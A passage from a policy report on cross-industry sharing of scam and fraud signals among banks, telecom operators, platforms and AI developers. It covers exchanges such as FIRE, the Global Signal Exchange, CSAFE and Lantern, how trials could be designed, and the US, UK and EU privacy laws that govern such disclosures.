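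The brief also distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting. Sharing is continuous, usually voluntary and multidirectional, while reporting follows a specific event and normally goes to an authority. The forum warns that companies will share less if taking part also triggers a duty to report to a regulator. It recommends voluntary channels for less serious incidents and early warning signs. Most individual scams would probably belong in such channels, but the forum's own channel does not accept them.

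Some information about scams has reached other developers through the forum. Before announcing the agreement, it had tried briefings on the main lessons of members' publications, including OpenAI's threat reports, and notified researchers at other firms. Such briefings would not reveal cases that OpenAI left out of its reports. OpenAI also shares signals directly with partners such as Meta, so members may discuss fraud even though the forum has said nothing about it.

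The forum plans to try sharing with developers that are not members and to build channels with governments. In August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group linked to the chipmaker Nvidia, announced plans for another exchange. Muncaster (2026), in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, reports that the exchange would cover threats from AI agents, which can carry out tasks on their own.

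### The planned AI-ISAC and the Gold Eagle group

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC) to spread information about AI security threats across critical industries. It gave the task to the Department of Homeland Security, together with the Commerce Department's AI standards center and the White House cyber director. According to Cybersecurity Dive, this would be the first ISAC for a technology rather than an industry. It might therefore put banks and AI developers in the same exchange.

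The plan raised the question of whether a new center would duplicate existing ones. The technology industry's ISAC responded with *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, which welcomed the attention to sharing but favored using the existing centers. In February 2026 Nick Andersen, of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), said that the administration also wanted to avoid an exchange too similar to what companies already had, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. A memo with several options was still going through the government, and he knew of no launch date.

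Experts outside the government also wanted more sharing. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues consulted more than 20 industry leaders, officials and specialists. The participants ranked information and incident sharing second in importance among measures to improve AI security, behind a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage of AI systems, and sixth for cost-effectiveness. The priorities cover threats that AI poses to other industries, but they focus on security, not consumer scams.

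On July 14, 2026, the White House announced a different group, Gold Eagle, which connects AI developers with companies that provide essential services such as banking, energy and health care. President Trump had ordered its creation in June through the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The Treasury leads it in consultation with CISA, the National Security Agency and the White House cyber director, and companies take part voluntarily.

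The Gold Eagle group deals with software flaws. Advanced AI models can find many of these flaws, which helps defenders repair them but also helps attackers who find them first. Members of the group coordinate their searches so that they do not all scan the same programs. They also check which flaws are real and decide which to repair first. Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reports that the group includes developers of open-source AI models, though the cyber director did not name them. In its launch announcement, the White House (2026) said that the group had already begun to receive and rank vulnerabilities.

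It is unclear how an AI-ISAC would fit alongside Gold Eagle, which already does part of what such a center might do, or who would set one up. SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026) describes a proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, to designate AI as critical infrastructure, like banking, and have CISA lead on its cybersecurity. But in October the president announced a new AI task force to coordinate with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. In *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, Geller (2026) found no sign of CISA in the task force. The agency was still absent from public discussion of it a month after the announcement.

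The task force has focused on reporting. At a meeting on November 12, members discussed national standards for how AI developers report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information, and ways to encourage critical industries to report AI-powered attacks. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) notes that these were possible approaches, not adopted rules, and that the 2015 law protecting companies that share cyber threat information was due to expire on December 11. As of early December, there was no sign that the AI-ISAC had opened.

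Neither arrangement appears to cover ordinary consumer fraud. The AI-ISAC's final scope is unknown, and it could help with some scams that overlap with cyberattacks. Cybersecurity Dive mentions sophisticated phishing among the threats the AI-ISAC might warn about, which could include fake emails to a bank's staff. Because the exchange is about AI security, it is less likely to cover cases where a customer sends money to a fake investment adviser. Gold Eagle might prevent some fraud indirectly, for example by helping a bank fix a flaw that would let thieves into customers' accounts, but its task does not include sharing records of scams.

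The order that created Gold Eagle does refer to the federal wire fraud and identity fraud laws, in a separate section on prosecution. That section directs the attorney general to prioritize enforcing them against people who use AI to break into computers, or who use it during a break-in to commit another crime. The offender in the invented case stole $24,000 without breaking into any computer.

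## Trials of sharing between industries

The scam in the invented case moved from a social platform to a messaging app and then to a bank, so no exchange within one industry could have followed it. Since 2023, companies in several countries have tried passing signals from one industry to another. The trials have led companies to close many accounts, some of which they might not have found alone. But the published results do not show how much the trials reduced customers' losses, and they contain almost nothing about offenders' use of AI.

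### Meta's exchange with British banks

Banks often hear about scams that began on another company's service. The consumer group Which? found that six in ten British fraud victims report to their bank (*Meta and UK banks share data to combat scams*). The advertisement or profile that deceived them may still be online, and the bank cannot remove it.

The Fraud Intelligence Reciprocal Exchange (FIRE) lets banks report fraud to Meta. In a six-month pilot, which Meta described in 2024, NatWest and Metro Bank sent the company 185 web addresses. Meta used them to remove about 20,000 accounts, and broke up a network that sold fake concert tickets to people in Britain and the United States.

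That is an average of 108 accounts for each address, so Meta must have used the banks' data mainly as a starting point for searching its own records. One large network could also account for most of the removals. Meta did not estimate how many of the accounts it would have found anyway, how many had contacted a victim, or whether the two banks' customers lost less money afterward.

A bank's report also tends to come late. In the invented case, the woman called her bank 55 days after her last payment, so a report to the social platform could have protected only later victims.

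Although the pilot is described as "reciprocal", its published results cover only data that the banks sent to Meta. Meta now sends data back too. Stop Scams UK's *What your membership delivered in 2025-26* (2026) describes a program in which Meta takes data on mule accounts, looks for related signals on its platforms and returns its findings daily. This gives members thousands of new signals a month.

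### How Stop Scams UK automated its transfers

Stop Scams UK, the industry group that helped run the 2022 workshops, also oversaw the FIRE pilot. Its own first trial of data sharing between banks, technology companies and telecom operators ran for two months in 2023, according to Identity Week. PYMNTS's *UK Banks Agree to Improve Data-Sharing in Anti-Fraud Battle* reports that the group's chief executive, Mark Tierney, later told the *Financial Times* that the amount of data shared had been "negligible". Tierney attributed the later improvement to an automated system that could move tens of thousands of data points a day.

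Some obstacles remained after automation. Tom Coombs, the group's product chief, said in Computer Weekly's *Stop Scams steps up to online fraud challenge* that one of the hardest parts was getting each member's legal team to let data leave the company. In spring 2025, 13 members, including Barclays, HSBC, Google, Meta, BT and Three, signed a joint statement supporting the work. Commsrisk's *UK Body Announces Fraud Info Sharing Pilots* noted that the statement gave no specifics about what the signatories would do. A year later, 26 of the group's 40 members were sharing data across industries.

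Block SIMs is the most fully described program. Fraudsters steal unused SIM cards, which can receive a one-time passcode even without credit, and use the numbers to open accounts at banks and online services. A telecom operator may notice the pattern and disable the cards, but by then the accounts exist. The operator sends the numbers to Stop Scams UK, which distributes them to banks, technology companies and other operators. Each recipient checks for accounts opened with those numbers, investigates any it finds, and decides whether to close them.

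By mid-2026 the group had shared 2.5 million records with 13 organizations, which had acted against 5,000 accounts, or one for every 500 records. The number of records shared is therefore a poor guide to the amount of fraud found. The low yield does not mean the program failed, because software can check each number easily and many of the stolen cards may never have been used at those 13 companies.

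A second program had a much higher yield. Stop Scams UK extracts phone numbers from thousands of fraudulent text messages and sends them to WhatsApp, which finds fraudulent activity on about half of them. These numbers had already appeared in a scam, which probably explains much of the difference. In the invented case, this program might have connected the text message to the investors' group if someone had recognized the text as fraudulent.

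The group also used telecom data to identify more than 1,500 suspected mule accounts before the banks did. This is better evidence than most because it compares what was found using shared data with what the banks had found alone. But the group does not report how much earlier it identified the accounts, and a bank might have closed some of them the next day.

The financial benefit is even less certain. Stop Scams UK puts the savings from the mule accounts at more than £5 million, or roughly £3,300 per account, but elsewhere calls the same sum an "estimated take down value". It also suggests that 159, a phone number that connects people to their bank, saved £4.5 million, assuming that 1% of calls prevented a loss of £1,000 each. If the share were 0.1%, the savings would be £450,000.

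Results from the group's other work may be less favorable or not yet ready. When Computer Weekly interviewed Coombs, the group had about 15 projects, of which roughly six were live and one was public.

VodafoneThree, a British mobile operator that works with banks to prevent scams, reports that a new security process blocked two million fraudulent text messages (Hale, 2026, *'No single organisation can tackle it alone'*). Three blocked more than 40 million scam texts in 2024, before it merged with Vodafone's British business, according to Stop Scams UK. Operators can therefore block many texts using mostly their own data. To show what the banks added, VodafoneThree would have to count the messages its filters would have missed without the banks' help.

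### The Global Signal Exchange

The British arrangements mostly connect companies within one country, whereas the Global Signal Exchange accepts signals from companies and governments in many countries. The exchange is a nonprofit co-founded by Google and owned by Oxford Information Labs. Members contribute web domains and other signals to a common pool that all members can search.

The data hub for online scams began as a pilot in October 2024. Google shared more than 100,000 web addresses of fraudulent merchants and took in about a million signals, according to Android Central's *Google's new alliance aims to outsmart online scams with data hub*. PPC Land reports that the pool grew to 380 million signals by September 2025 and 1.2 billion by June 2026. Part of the growth came from new types of data, so the tripling between those two dates does not mean that members were detecting three times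 as much fraud.

The exchange's best-documented success started when Britain's National Crime Agency submitted a much smaller batch of 87 email addresses and four web addresses. Google's staff analyzed them and found a cluster of Gmail accounts linked to a criminal network in West Africa, which was running invoice fraud, extortion and government impersonation. The work led to action against nearly 50,000 accounts and identified more than 5,000 fake websites, according to Mobile Europe's *UK’s Global Signal Exchange wins UN and hyperscalers’ backing*. Google then sent the agency a criminal referral.

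The exchange published this case to illustrate what it calls a "multiplier effect", so it is unlikely to be typical. A fairer test would report the results of every batch the agency submitted. The case also involved a police agency and a technology company, but no bank that could report victims' losses. In spring 2026 the exchange was still in talks with major banks and payment companies about joining.

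In June 2026 the exchange added a tool that lets members report automatically whether a signal they received pointed to real fraud. They previously had to do this by hand. If enough members use the tool, the exchange could publish an accuracy rate, which would be more informative than the size of its pool of signals.

Few other exchanges work across borders. Maxwell (2026), in *FFIS Research*, introduces a survey of platforms for analyzing fraud data jointly. The fraud-detection company Nasdaq Verafin sponsored the survey. Only two of the 37 platforms surveyed share personal data across national borders, according to Salv, the company behind one of the two. The other serves banks in Norway, Denmark and Iceland. Yet 91% of anti-fraud leaders in the research considered cross-border sharing essential.

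### Canada's exchange of confirmed cases

Canada's Cross-Sector Anti-Fraud Exchange (CSAFE) accepts only data on confirmed fraud. EnStream, a joint venture of the telecom companies Bell, Rogers and Telus, launched it on October 14, 2026 (EnStream, 2026). The other six founding participants are banks and financial groups: BMO, CIBC, Desjardins, National Bank, RBC and Scotiabank.

Participants submit confirmed cases to one platform and use each other's cases to improve their own fraud detection. *Rogers, Bell and Telus Team Up With Canada's Banks to Fight Scams* (Quintet, 2026) explains that this could help them spot suspicious activity when someone opens an account, verifies an identity or makes a transaction. For example, a bank that confirms someone opened an account with a stolen identity could alert a phone company where the same person is applying for a contract.

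Requiring confirmation should put fewer innocent customers under suspicion, but it also delays the warning. In the invented case, the woman's bank could not have confirmed anything before day 155. The rule makes the data more promising for research, though much depends on what counts as confirmation. A bank might consider a case confirmed once it accepts the customer's account of events, while Cifas requires evidence strong enough for a report to the police.

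CIBC and Rogers tested the idea in a pilot. According to Telecompaper's *Canadian telcos, financial firms launch shared fraud intelligence exchange*, the pilot demonstrated the value of wider sharing, but the companies do not seem to have published its length or any figures to support this. The full exchange is too new to have results. Canadians reported losing about C$700 million to fraud in 2025, according to the Canadian Bankers Association, but a change in that total would be weak evidence of whether the exchange works because many other things affect reported losses.

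No social platform or AI developer is among the founders, although EnStream has invited technology companies to join. For now, the exchange could link a phone account to a bank account, but not to the advertisement or chatbot used in a scam.

### Legal duties in Australia and Singapore

Participation in the British and Canadian exchanges is voluntary. Australia plans to make some sharing compulsory through its Scams Prevention Framework, which parliament passed in February 2025. Companies in the covered industries will have to report "actionable scam intelligence" to a regulator. Broadly, a company has such intelligence once it has reasonable grounds to suspect that activity on its service is a scam. A government consultation has since clarified the scope of the term, according to the law firm Ashurst.

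Australia's Scams Prevention Framework is law, but most of it is not yet in force. On May 28, 2026, the government designated banking, telecommunications and key digital platforms as the first industries under the framework (Australian Treasury, *Albanese Government steps up industry protections to stop scams*, 2026). It also released draft rules and industry codes and took comments on them until June 25 (Corrs Chambers Westgarth, *Developing the Scams Prevention Framework*, 2026).

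Companies had to join the Australian Financial Complaints Authority, which settles customers' disputes, by September 1. Most of the other duties begin on March 31, 2027, and the rest should follow by the end of that year, according to *Scams Prevention Framework*, from ASIC, the country's financial regulator. Martin (2026) reports in *ASIC moves to update AFCA oversight ahead of scams framework* that ASIC was still consulting in late October 2026 on how to oversee the complaints authority's new role.

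There are therefore no outcomes to assess. Australians reported scam losses of at least A$2.03 billion in 2024, according to ANAO, the national auditor. The Adviser's *Scams prevention starts outside the perimeter* (2026) cites a figure of A$2.18 billion for 2025 from the government's National Anti-Scam Centre. This increase of about 7% came before the main duties applied, so it is not evidence against the framework. Measuring the effect later will also be difficult, because the duties start on the same day for banks, telecom operators and platforms, leaving no similar companies outside the rules for comparison.

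One proposal could make the records less detailed. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin (2026), the draft rules would automatically reimburse victims with verified losses below A$3,000, without a full investigation. Victims would get their money sooner, but companies might never find out how the scam worked in many of these smaller cases.

In April 2024 Singapore's central bank opened COSMIC, a platform on which six large banks can share customer information under a dedicated law. But COSMIC deals with money laundering and the financing of terrorism and weapons, and it began with banks alone. In September 2025 Singapore became the first government to join the Global Signal Exchange, a voluntary international sharing scheme. Membership gives it access to other members' signals, but does not by itself oblige the country's banks or telecom operators to contribute any. There seem to be no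 public figures on what membership has achieved.

### Lantern, an older exchange outside fraud

Platforms have more experience sharing signals about child sexual exploitation. The Tech Coalition, an industry group, launched Lantern for this purpose in 2023. The Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025* lists 28 technology companies and three financial institutions as members.

When a Lantern member finds abuse on its service, it can upload a signal with at least one label from a shared list. Other members compare the signal with their own data, but they must investigate and find a violation of their own rules before acting. They may not ban accounts automatically because of a signal.

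One case began when police asked Meta about a man who was sharing abuse material. Meta found signs of payments, and shared signals and an explanation of the case through Lantern. Block, which runs the payment service Cash App, used them to identify 18 accounts connected to suspected sales or purchases of abuse material. The payments would have been hard to recognize without the context from Meta. Banks have the same difficulty with a scam victim's transfers, which can look ordinary to a bank that doesn't know about the conversation behind them.

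Members shared 983,602 signals in 2025:

| Type of signal | Number shared in 2025 | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Web addresses | 574,702 | 58.4% |
| Digital fingerprints of files | 369,230 | 37.5% |
| Keywords and prompts for generative AI | 32,729 | 3.3% |
| Account information | 6,941 | 0.7% |

These signals contributed to action against about 31,500 accounts, 27,646 web addresses and 17,778 pieces of content. The counts exclude action by the company that uploaded the signal, so they come closer to measuring what sharing added than most figures from fraud exchanges do. They may be too low because reporting results is voluntary and only 26 companies reported.

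More signals did not lead to more closed accounts. Members shared almost as many signals in 2025 as in the previous two years combined. They have acted against 164,575 accounts since the launch, but only about 19% of those in 2025. This may be partly because members shared less account information than the year before, although changes in how companies track results could also affect the comparison.

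Lantern has also begun to cover AI. Members shared 5,641 signals about AI-related abuse content in 2025, up from 327 in 2024. All were web addresses from social media companies, and the most common type led to "nudify" services. The increase may reflect a decision to report these services more often, and the Tech Coalition warns against using its signal counts to measure how common a harm is. The coalition plans to recruit more AI companies in 2026 and create a working group for them.

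Two of Lantern's practices could be useful in a fraud exchange. Members can label a signal with the number of the report they sent to NCMEC, the US clearing house. A similar reference number for scams would help researchers avoid counting one incident twice. Members can also attach context to a signal, as Meta did for Block.

Fraud signals are also harder to share because a digital fingerprint can identify a known abuse image wherever it appears, while the same investment pitch could come from a scammer or a licensed adviser. The Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2024* states that Lantern is not open to researchers, charities, police or governments, so nobody outside the industry can check its results against the underlying signals.

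### Where AI developers have joined

OpenAI has joined several efforts against scams, but these do not yet seem to give banks regular access to what OpenAI learns from the accounts it bans. In December 2025 it became a Foundation Member of the Global Anti-Scam Alliance, a nonprofit that brings together companies, governments and police. OpenAI agreed to contribute to research, the group's advisory board and cooperation between industries, but the announcement does not mention a duty to share any particular data.

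In March 2026 OpenAI and the alliance launched Scam.org, which offers advice to scam victims in more than 50 languages. People can also report scams there, and the alliance can pass the details to companies and perhaps the police, according to Fox News' *OpenAI fights back as scammers use tech to grab cash and data*. Scam.org has since joined the Global Signal Exchange, so a victim's report could reach a company the victim has never heard of. But like complaints to the FBI, these reports may not show whether the offender used AI.

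Days after the launch, OpenAI signed the *Industry Accord Against Online Scams & Fraud* (2026) at a United Nations summit in Vienna. *Google has signed the Industry Accord Against Online Scams and Fraud* (Courington, 2026) lists the other signatories as Adobe, Amazon, Google, Levi Strauss, LinkedIn, Match Group, Meta, Microsoft, Pinterest and Target. Several of them develop AI models, but the list does not include Anthropic or any bank or telecom operator.

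The accord describes itself as a "voluntary set of principles and actions". On cooperation, it commits the 11 companies to:

- "undertake collective efforts to share best practices and other information" on scams, where the law permits
- "explore pathways to share best-in-class mechanisms and processes" for dealing with scams
- provide or adopt a process through which police and "trusted government partners" can report suspected scams

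Other commitments cover security features, rules against scams, privacy and public education. None of them sets a deadline, specifies which data a company must share or requires it to publish results. A company could meet the commitment to share information by describing general trends at a conference, without sharing any phone numbers.

The accord mentions the Global Signal Exchange only as an example of where companies might share information, although Mobile Europe describes the accord as recognizing the exchange as a designated platform for sharing. The accord also calls for payment services to impose stricter checks than communication services do. Some signatories run payment services, but the banks that would do much of the checking did not sign.

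The GSMA, the telecom operators' trade association, represented them at the summit and endorsed a separate framework. That framework's principles also include information sharing, according to Kight and Jagueneau in *Strengthening the Global Fight Against Fraud and Scams*.

OpenAI shares signals directly with some companies, as it did with WhatsApp in the Poipet case. Sharing them with banks could be just as useful. Suppose the offender in the invented case had pasted the mule's bank account number into the chatbot while translating payment instructions. The developer banned the offender's chatbot account on day 90. If it had sent the number to the mule's bank that day, the bank might have stopped the woman's last payment on day 100. None of the trials described here has published a result from this kind of sharing.

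### What a better trial would measure

The published results are mostly counts of accounts, websites or messages. The companies that took part usually did the counting themselves, and they seldom estimated what would have happened without the shared data.

| Trial or exchange | Who sent what to whom | Period | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIRE pilot | Two banks sent web addresses to Meta | 6 months | About 20,000 accounts removed |
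| First Stop Scams UK trial | Banks, technology companies and telecom operators exchanged data | 2 months in 2023 | "Negligible" sharing |
| Block SIMs | Telecom operators sent phone numbers to 13 organizations | Total by mid-2026 | Action against 5,000 accounts |
| Global Signal Exchange case | A police agency sent 91 signals to Google | Not stated | Nearly 50,000 accounts disrupted |
| CSAFE pilot | CIBC and Rogers shared fraud intelligence | Not stated | No figures |
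| VodafoneThree | The operator worked with banks | Not stated | 2 million texts blocked |
| Lantern | Platforms and financial firms shared signals with each other | 2025 | About 31,500 accounts acted against |

Removing an account does not prevent a fixed amount of financial loss, because offenders can replace accounts quickly. However, closing one mule account an hour before a large transfer could protect someone's savings, even though it would add only one to the number of accounts removed.

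A better trial would measure customers' losses and include a comparison group. Suppose 20 similar banks want to join an exchange, and the organizers choose 10 at random to start in January while the others wait until July. Before the trial, each bank's customers lose an average of £1 million a month. By spring, monthly losses have fallen to £800,000 at the banks that joined. They have also fallen to £900,000 at the banks still waiting, perhaps because police have arrested a large gang. The exchange's apparent effect is the difference between the two groups, £100,000 per bank each month, rather than the full £200,000 fall at the banks that joined.

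Even this estimate could be too high if scammers moved from the first group of banks to the second, so the organizers would also need to check whether total losses fell across all 20 banks. With only ten banks in each group, one very large fraud could distort the result, so they should report the number of victims as well as the money lost.

Organizers could also run a trial within an existing exchange. A company that receives hundreds of thousands of phone numbers may be unable to investigate every match at once. It could deal with urgent cases first and check the rest in random order, then compare losses connected to the accounts checked in the first week with losses connected to those checked in the fourth. The trial would add no delay beyond what the company's limited staff already causes.

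The organizers could survey random samples of customers at both groups of banks to include losses that victims never report. In a Global Anti-Scam Alliance survey of 58,900 adults in 42 markets, 9% had lost money to a scam in the past year, but only 3% had reported a scam to the authorities.

They would also need to record how many innocent customers had an account closed or a payment delayed, and how much earlier the recipient learned of misuse from a shared signal than from its own detection. An exchange that cut losses but also blocked thousands of legitimate payments might not be worthwhile.

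Swift (2025), which carries payment messages between banks, worked with 13 of them to test a fraud-detection model trained on their combined data. The model was twice as effective as one trained on a single institution's data. But the experiment used ten million artificial transactions, so real offenders had no chance to change tactics in response. It also involved only banks, so it could not test whether data from a phone company or AI developer would have improved the model further.

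## Privacy and confidentiality law

Real customer records are harder to pool than Swift's artificial transactions, because privacy and confidentiality laws limit who may share them with whom. Some laws forbid a disclosure outright, and others allow it under conditions that are hard to interpret, so firms also withhold data they could lawfully share. US banks have a dedicated arrangement for sharing with each other, but AI developers, telecom operators and platforms cannot join it.

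### Section 314(b) and the guidance of June 2026

Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act, the anti-terrorism law that Congress passed in October 2001, gives financial firms a safe harbor when they share information about customers. The detailed conditions are in a federal regulation, eCFR's *Voluntary information sharing among financial institutions*. To keep the protection, a firm must:

- be a financial institution that has to run an anti-money-laundering program, or an association whose members are all such institutions
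- register with FinCEN every year and check that the recipient has registered too
- share for the purpose of identifying or reporting activity that it suspects may involve money laundering or terrorism
- keep the information secure, and use what it receives only for that purpose, for decisions about accounts and transactions, or to comply with related rules

The list does not mention fraud. FinCEN includes it through the definition of money laundering, which covers certain transactions involving the proceeds of other crimes, including wire fraud and bank fraud. In the invented case, the holder of the mule account bought cryptocurrency with stolen money, so a bank that suspected the fraud would also have reason to suspect laundering.

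FinCEN made this reading explicit in a fact sheet published on June 12, 2026. A bank that suspects fraud can share information in real time without identifying specific proceeds being laundered, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Expands Section 314(b) Information-Sharing Guidance to Incorporate Fraud*. The woman's bank could therefore call the mule's bank while her first transfer was still pending. McDermott's *FinCEN clarifies the scope of Section 314(b) information sharing includes fraud* (2026) explains that the information also need not concern an existing customer of the institution receiving it, so a bank can warn others about an account before any of their customers pay into it.

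The U.S. Department of the Treasury gave examples of what banks can share, including video footage, internet addresses and warning signs such as a new payee followed by a large transfer. Sidley's *Beyond AML* adds device identification numbers and banks' decisions to open or close accounts.

Much of this was already FinCEN's position. Its *Section 314(b) Fact Sheet* (2020) listed fraud among the crimes behind money laundering and did not require a bank to identify specific proceeds. The main change is that banks now have a plain statement to rely on. That could still matter because, according to McDermott, banks had hesitated to share information about fraud under the program.

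Some doubt remains because the fact sheet interprets the law without changing it. Daniel Stipano, a former banking regulator, pointed out in American Banker's *Banks can share fraud data in real time, Fincen says* that the safe harbor covers suspected money laundering and terrorist financing, not fraud itself. He added that no court has tested FinCEN's interpretation. Customers can still sue if they believe a bank wrongly disclosed their information, and a later administration could rewrite the guidance. Banks have asked Congress to write protection for sharing fraud data into law. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance Clarifying Fraud-Related Information Sharing Under Section 314(b)* (2026) confirms that the program remains voluntary for now.

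The limits on use also restrict research. A bank may use the data it receives to block a mule account, but the regulation's permitted purposes do not include studying AI's role in fraud or checking safety evaluations. A bank that gave researchers another bank's data could lose the safe harbor. A bank could give researchers its own records, but only under other privacy laws and without the safe harbor.

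### Which companies the safe harbor leaves out

Most of the companies in the invented case could not be protected parties, even if all of them were American and wanted to share:

| Company | Can section 314(b) protect it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Victim's bank and mule's bank | Yes, if both register | Banks must run anti-money-laundering programs |
| Cryptocurrency exchange | Usually, if it registers | It normally counts as a money services business, which is eligible |
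| Telecom operator | No | Carrying calls and messages does not make it a financial institution |
| Social platform and messaging app | No, though a payments subsidiary might qualify | Advertising and messaging are not financial services |
| AI developer | No | Running a chatbot is not a financial service |

If an association of banks admitted an AI developer, it would no longer meet the definition, because every member has to be a financial institution. However, FinCEN's 2020 fact sheet allowed an outside company to set up and operate an association. If FinCEN still takes that view, an AI developer could run the software through which banks share data, but could not contribute its own records as a member.

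A bank without a safe harbor may still be allowed to share information. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the main US law on the privacy of bank customers, restricts disclosures to other companies but allows some to prevent fraud. The woman's bank could probably use this exception to send the social platform some details of her case. It could more easily send the address of the fake trading site, which is not customer information. But if someone sued, the bank would have to show that the exception applied. It also could not simply forward what the mule's bank had told it under section 314(b), because the limits on use would still apply. The 2015 US law on sharing cyber threat information protects more kinds of company, but it was written for attacks on computer systems.

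### Why suspicious activity reports stay secret

A bank may not disclose a suspicious activity report, or any information that would reveal whether one exists, even to another registered bank. This secrecy makes it harder for suspects to move their money or destroy evidence before investigators act, and it protects the employees who file the reports. It also protects customers, because the suspicion may turn out to be wrong.

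Banks can still share the facts behind a report, as Clyde & Co's *FinCEN Issues New Guidance on Section 314(b) Information Sharing* (2026) explains. The mule's bank could tell the woman's bank that $500 had arrived and left within the hour, but not that it had reported this to FinCEN. Banks considering a joint report may discuss it with each other.

A shared incident corpus could include transactions, but not a field showing whether a bank had filed a suspicious activity report, because even a "no" would be a disclosure. FinCEN receives all the reports, so it is better placed to publish a total, such as the number that contain its deepfake keyword, without revealing any individual report.

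### What telecoms, platforms and AI developers may disclose

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 limits what US communications companies may reveal about their users. Its central ban stops companies that offer electronic communication services to the public from knowingly disclosing the contents of users' communications to anyone (reproduced in Counsel Stack, *Voluntary disclosure of customer communications or records*). Such companies include cell phone companies, email providers and social media platforms (Congressional Research Service, 2022). The act also covers remote computing services, such as cloud storage.

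The act has several exceptions. For example, a company may disclose a message if the sender or a recipient consents, or if the company must disclose it to protect its own rights or property. The act has no general exception for preventing fraud against another company's customers.

The act has looser rules for records about a user, such as a name, phone number or login time. It generally lets companies give these records to other private companies, but not to the government without legal process or an exception. A separate law covers phone companies' records of customers' calls, with an exception for protecting users from fraudulent use of the phone service.

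These rules make it easier to share signals than incident records. In the invented case, the messaging app could probably give a bank the phone number behind "Daniel Marsh", but it would need an exception to share the conversation, which shows how he deceived the woman.

Whether the act covers chatbots is less certain. Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, argues that it does, because courts have long treated exchanges between a user and a website as electronic communications, and search queries as the contents of communications. Prompts and replies would then be contents too. A federal agent cited the act when applying for a warrant to OpenAI, although Pfefferkorn acknowledges that the agent may just have copied standard wording. Lawyers on a panel summarized in Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* also thought that many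 chatbots probably fall under the act, but that a court could decide otherwise because the act's definitions are outdated.

In 2024, however, a California appeals court held that Meta and Snap fall outside the act because they can access and use their customers' information for their own business. If other courts adopted this reasoning, it might also exclude AI developers that train models on their customers' chats. The digital rights group EFF has asked the California Supreme Court to overrule the decision.

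A money mule's bank account number is one of the most useful signals a developer could share, but if an offender pastes it into a prompt, it may legally be part of the contents of a communication. The developer would then need an exception before sending it to the bank. It might argue that it was protecting its own service from abuse, or that users had consented by accepting its terms, but neither argument is certain to succeed. The email address used to open the chatbot account would be a simpler case, because it is a record about the user.

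Sharing totals should cause fewer problems. The US Department of Justice has taken the view that the act does not bar companies from giving the government aggregate data that contain no message contents and identify nobody. The number of accounts banned for fraud would fit that description.

### Britain and the European Union

In Britain and the EU, a company needs a legal basis for any use of personal data, which includes a phone number or account number linked to a person. Consent is rarely practical for fighting fraud, since offenders would refuse. Companies can instead rely on "legitimate interests", which requires them to have a genuine purpose, show that sharing is necessary for it, and check that the person's interests do not outweigh it.

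The preamble to the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) names fraud prevention as a legitimate interest. Britain has its own version of the GDPR, and its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 recognizes preventing crime as an interest for which companies can skip the balancing test, although the sharing must still be necessary.

The EU and UK both have stricter rules for data about criminal offenses, which can include an allegation that a named person laundered money. In the EU, a private company generally needs specific authorization in EU or national law to handle such data. A bank could therefore have a legitimate interest in preventing fraud but still lack permission to circulate a list of suspected offenders. The UK's Data Protection Act 2018 allows companies to use these data to prevent fraud under certain conditions.

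In September 2026, the trade body Comms Council UK published guidance for telecom operators that were unsure when they could share data. Mobile News' *Telecoms providers get green light to share data in fraud fight* reports that the government and the telecom regulator worked on it, with input from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law. The guidance covers sharing with other operators, banks, police and fraud prevention organizations. Relevant data can include phone numbers, internet addresses, bank account details and call recordings. Operators may share personal data when necessary and proportionate, and should send only the minimum required.

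The guidance gives two examples of successful sharing. In one, data from several telecom companies helped identify an "SMS blaster", a device sending fraudulent texts on a large scale, and the investigation led to a conviction. In the other, telecom data helped banks find businesses that fraudsters might be targeting, so the banks could add checks before money was lost.

Andy Curry, the ICO's head of investigations, said data protection law "is not a barrier to sharing information to prevent fraud" and that organizations acting in good faith and taking reasonable steps could expect the ICO's support. This assurance is not a safe harbor. The guidance also contains no definitive list of data that operators can always share, so their lawyers still have to judge each type of case.

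A 2015 EU payments directive adds a narrower permission. It requires member states to let payment firms process personal data when necessary to prevent, investigate and detect payment fraud. In November 2025, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed on a Payment Services Regulation that would replace much of the directive. The regulation's duties would apply only after a transition period, so the directive's permission still matters.

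The European Commission's original 2023 proposal for that regulation set a specific rule for sharing. Payment firms could exchange a payee's account number once they had sufficient evidence of fraud, and two complaints about the account from different customers of the same firm would be enough. In the invented case, the woman's single complaint might not have met that standard. The proposal covered exchanges between payment firms, so it would not have allowed an AI developer to join.

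### Prohibitions and doubts

Firms that cite "privacy law" as a reason not to share data may mean that the law clearly bans it, or that the law is unclear and their lawyers prefer not to test it. Guidance can settle some of the unclear cases, but only a change in the law can remove a ban.

| Disclosure | Position in law | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| A US bank tells another bank that it filed a suspicious activity report | Forbidden, except for joint reports | Little |
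| A US bank sends a registered bank the number of a suspected mule account | Allowed | Whether a court would agree that the safe harbor covers fraud |
| A US messaging app sends a bank the text of a chat | Forbidden unless an exception applies, such as a participant's consent | Whether the law covers companies that use customers' data themselves |
| A US messaging app sends a bank an offender's phone number | Generally allowed | Whether the app has promised its users more privacy |
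| A US AI developer sends a bank an account number found in a prompt | Unsettled | Whether prompts count as contents, and whether an exception applies |
| A British telecom operator sends a bank phone numbers linked to fraud | Allowed if necessary and proportionate | How much data a particular case justifies |

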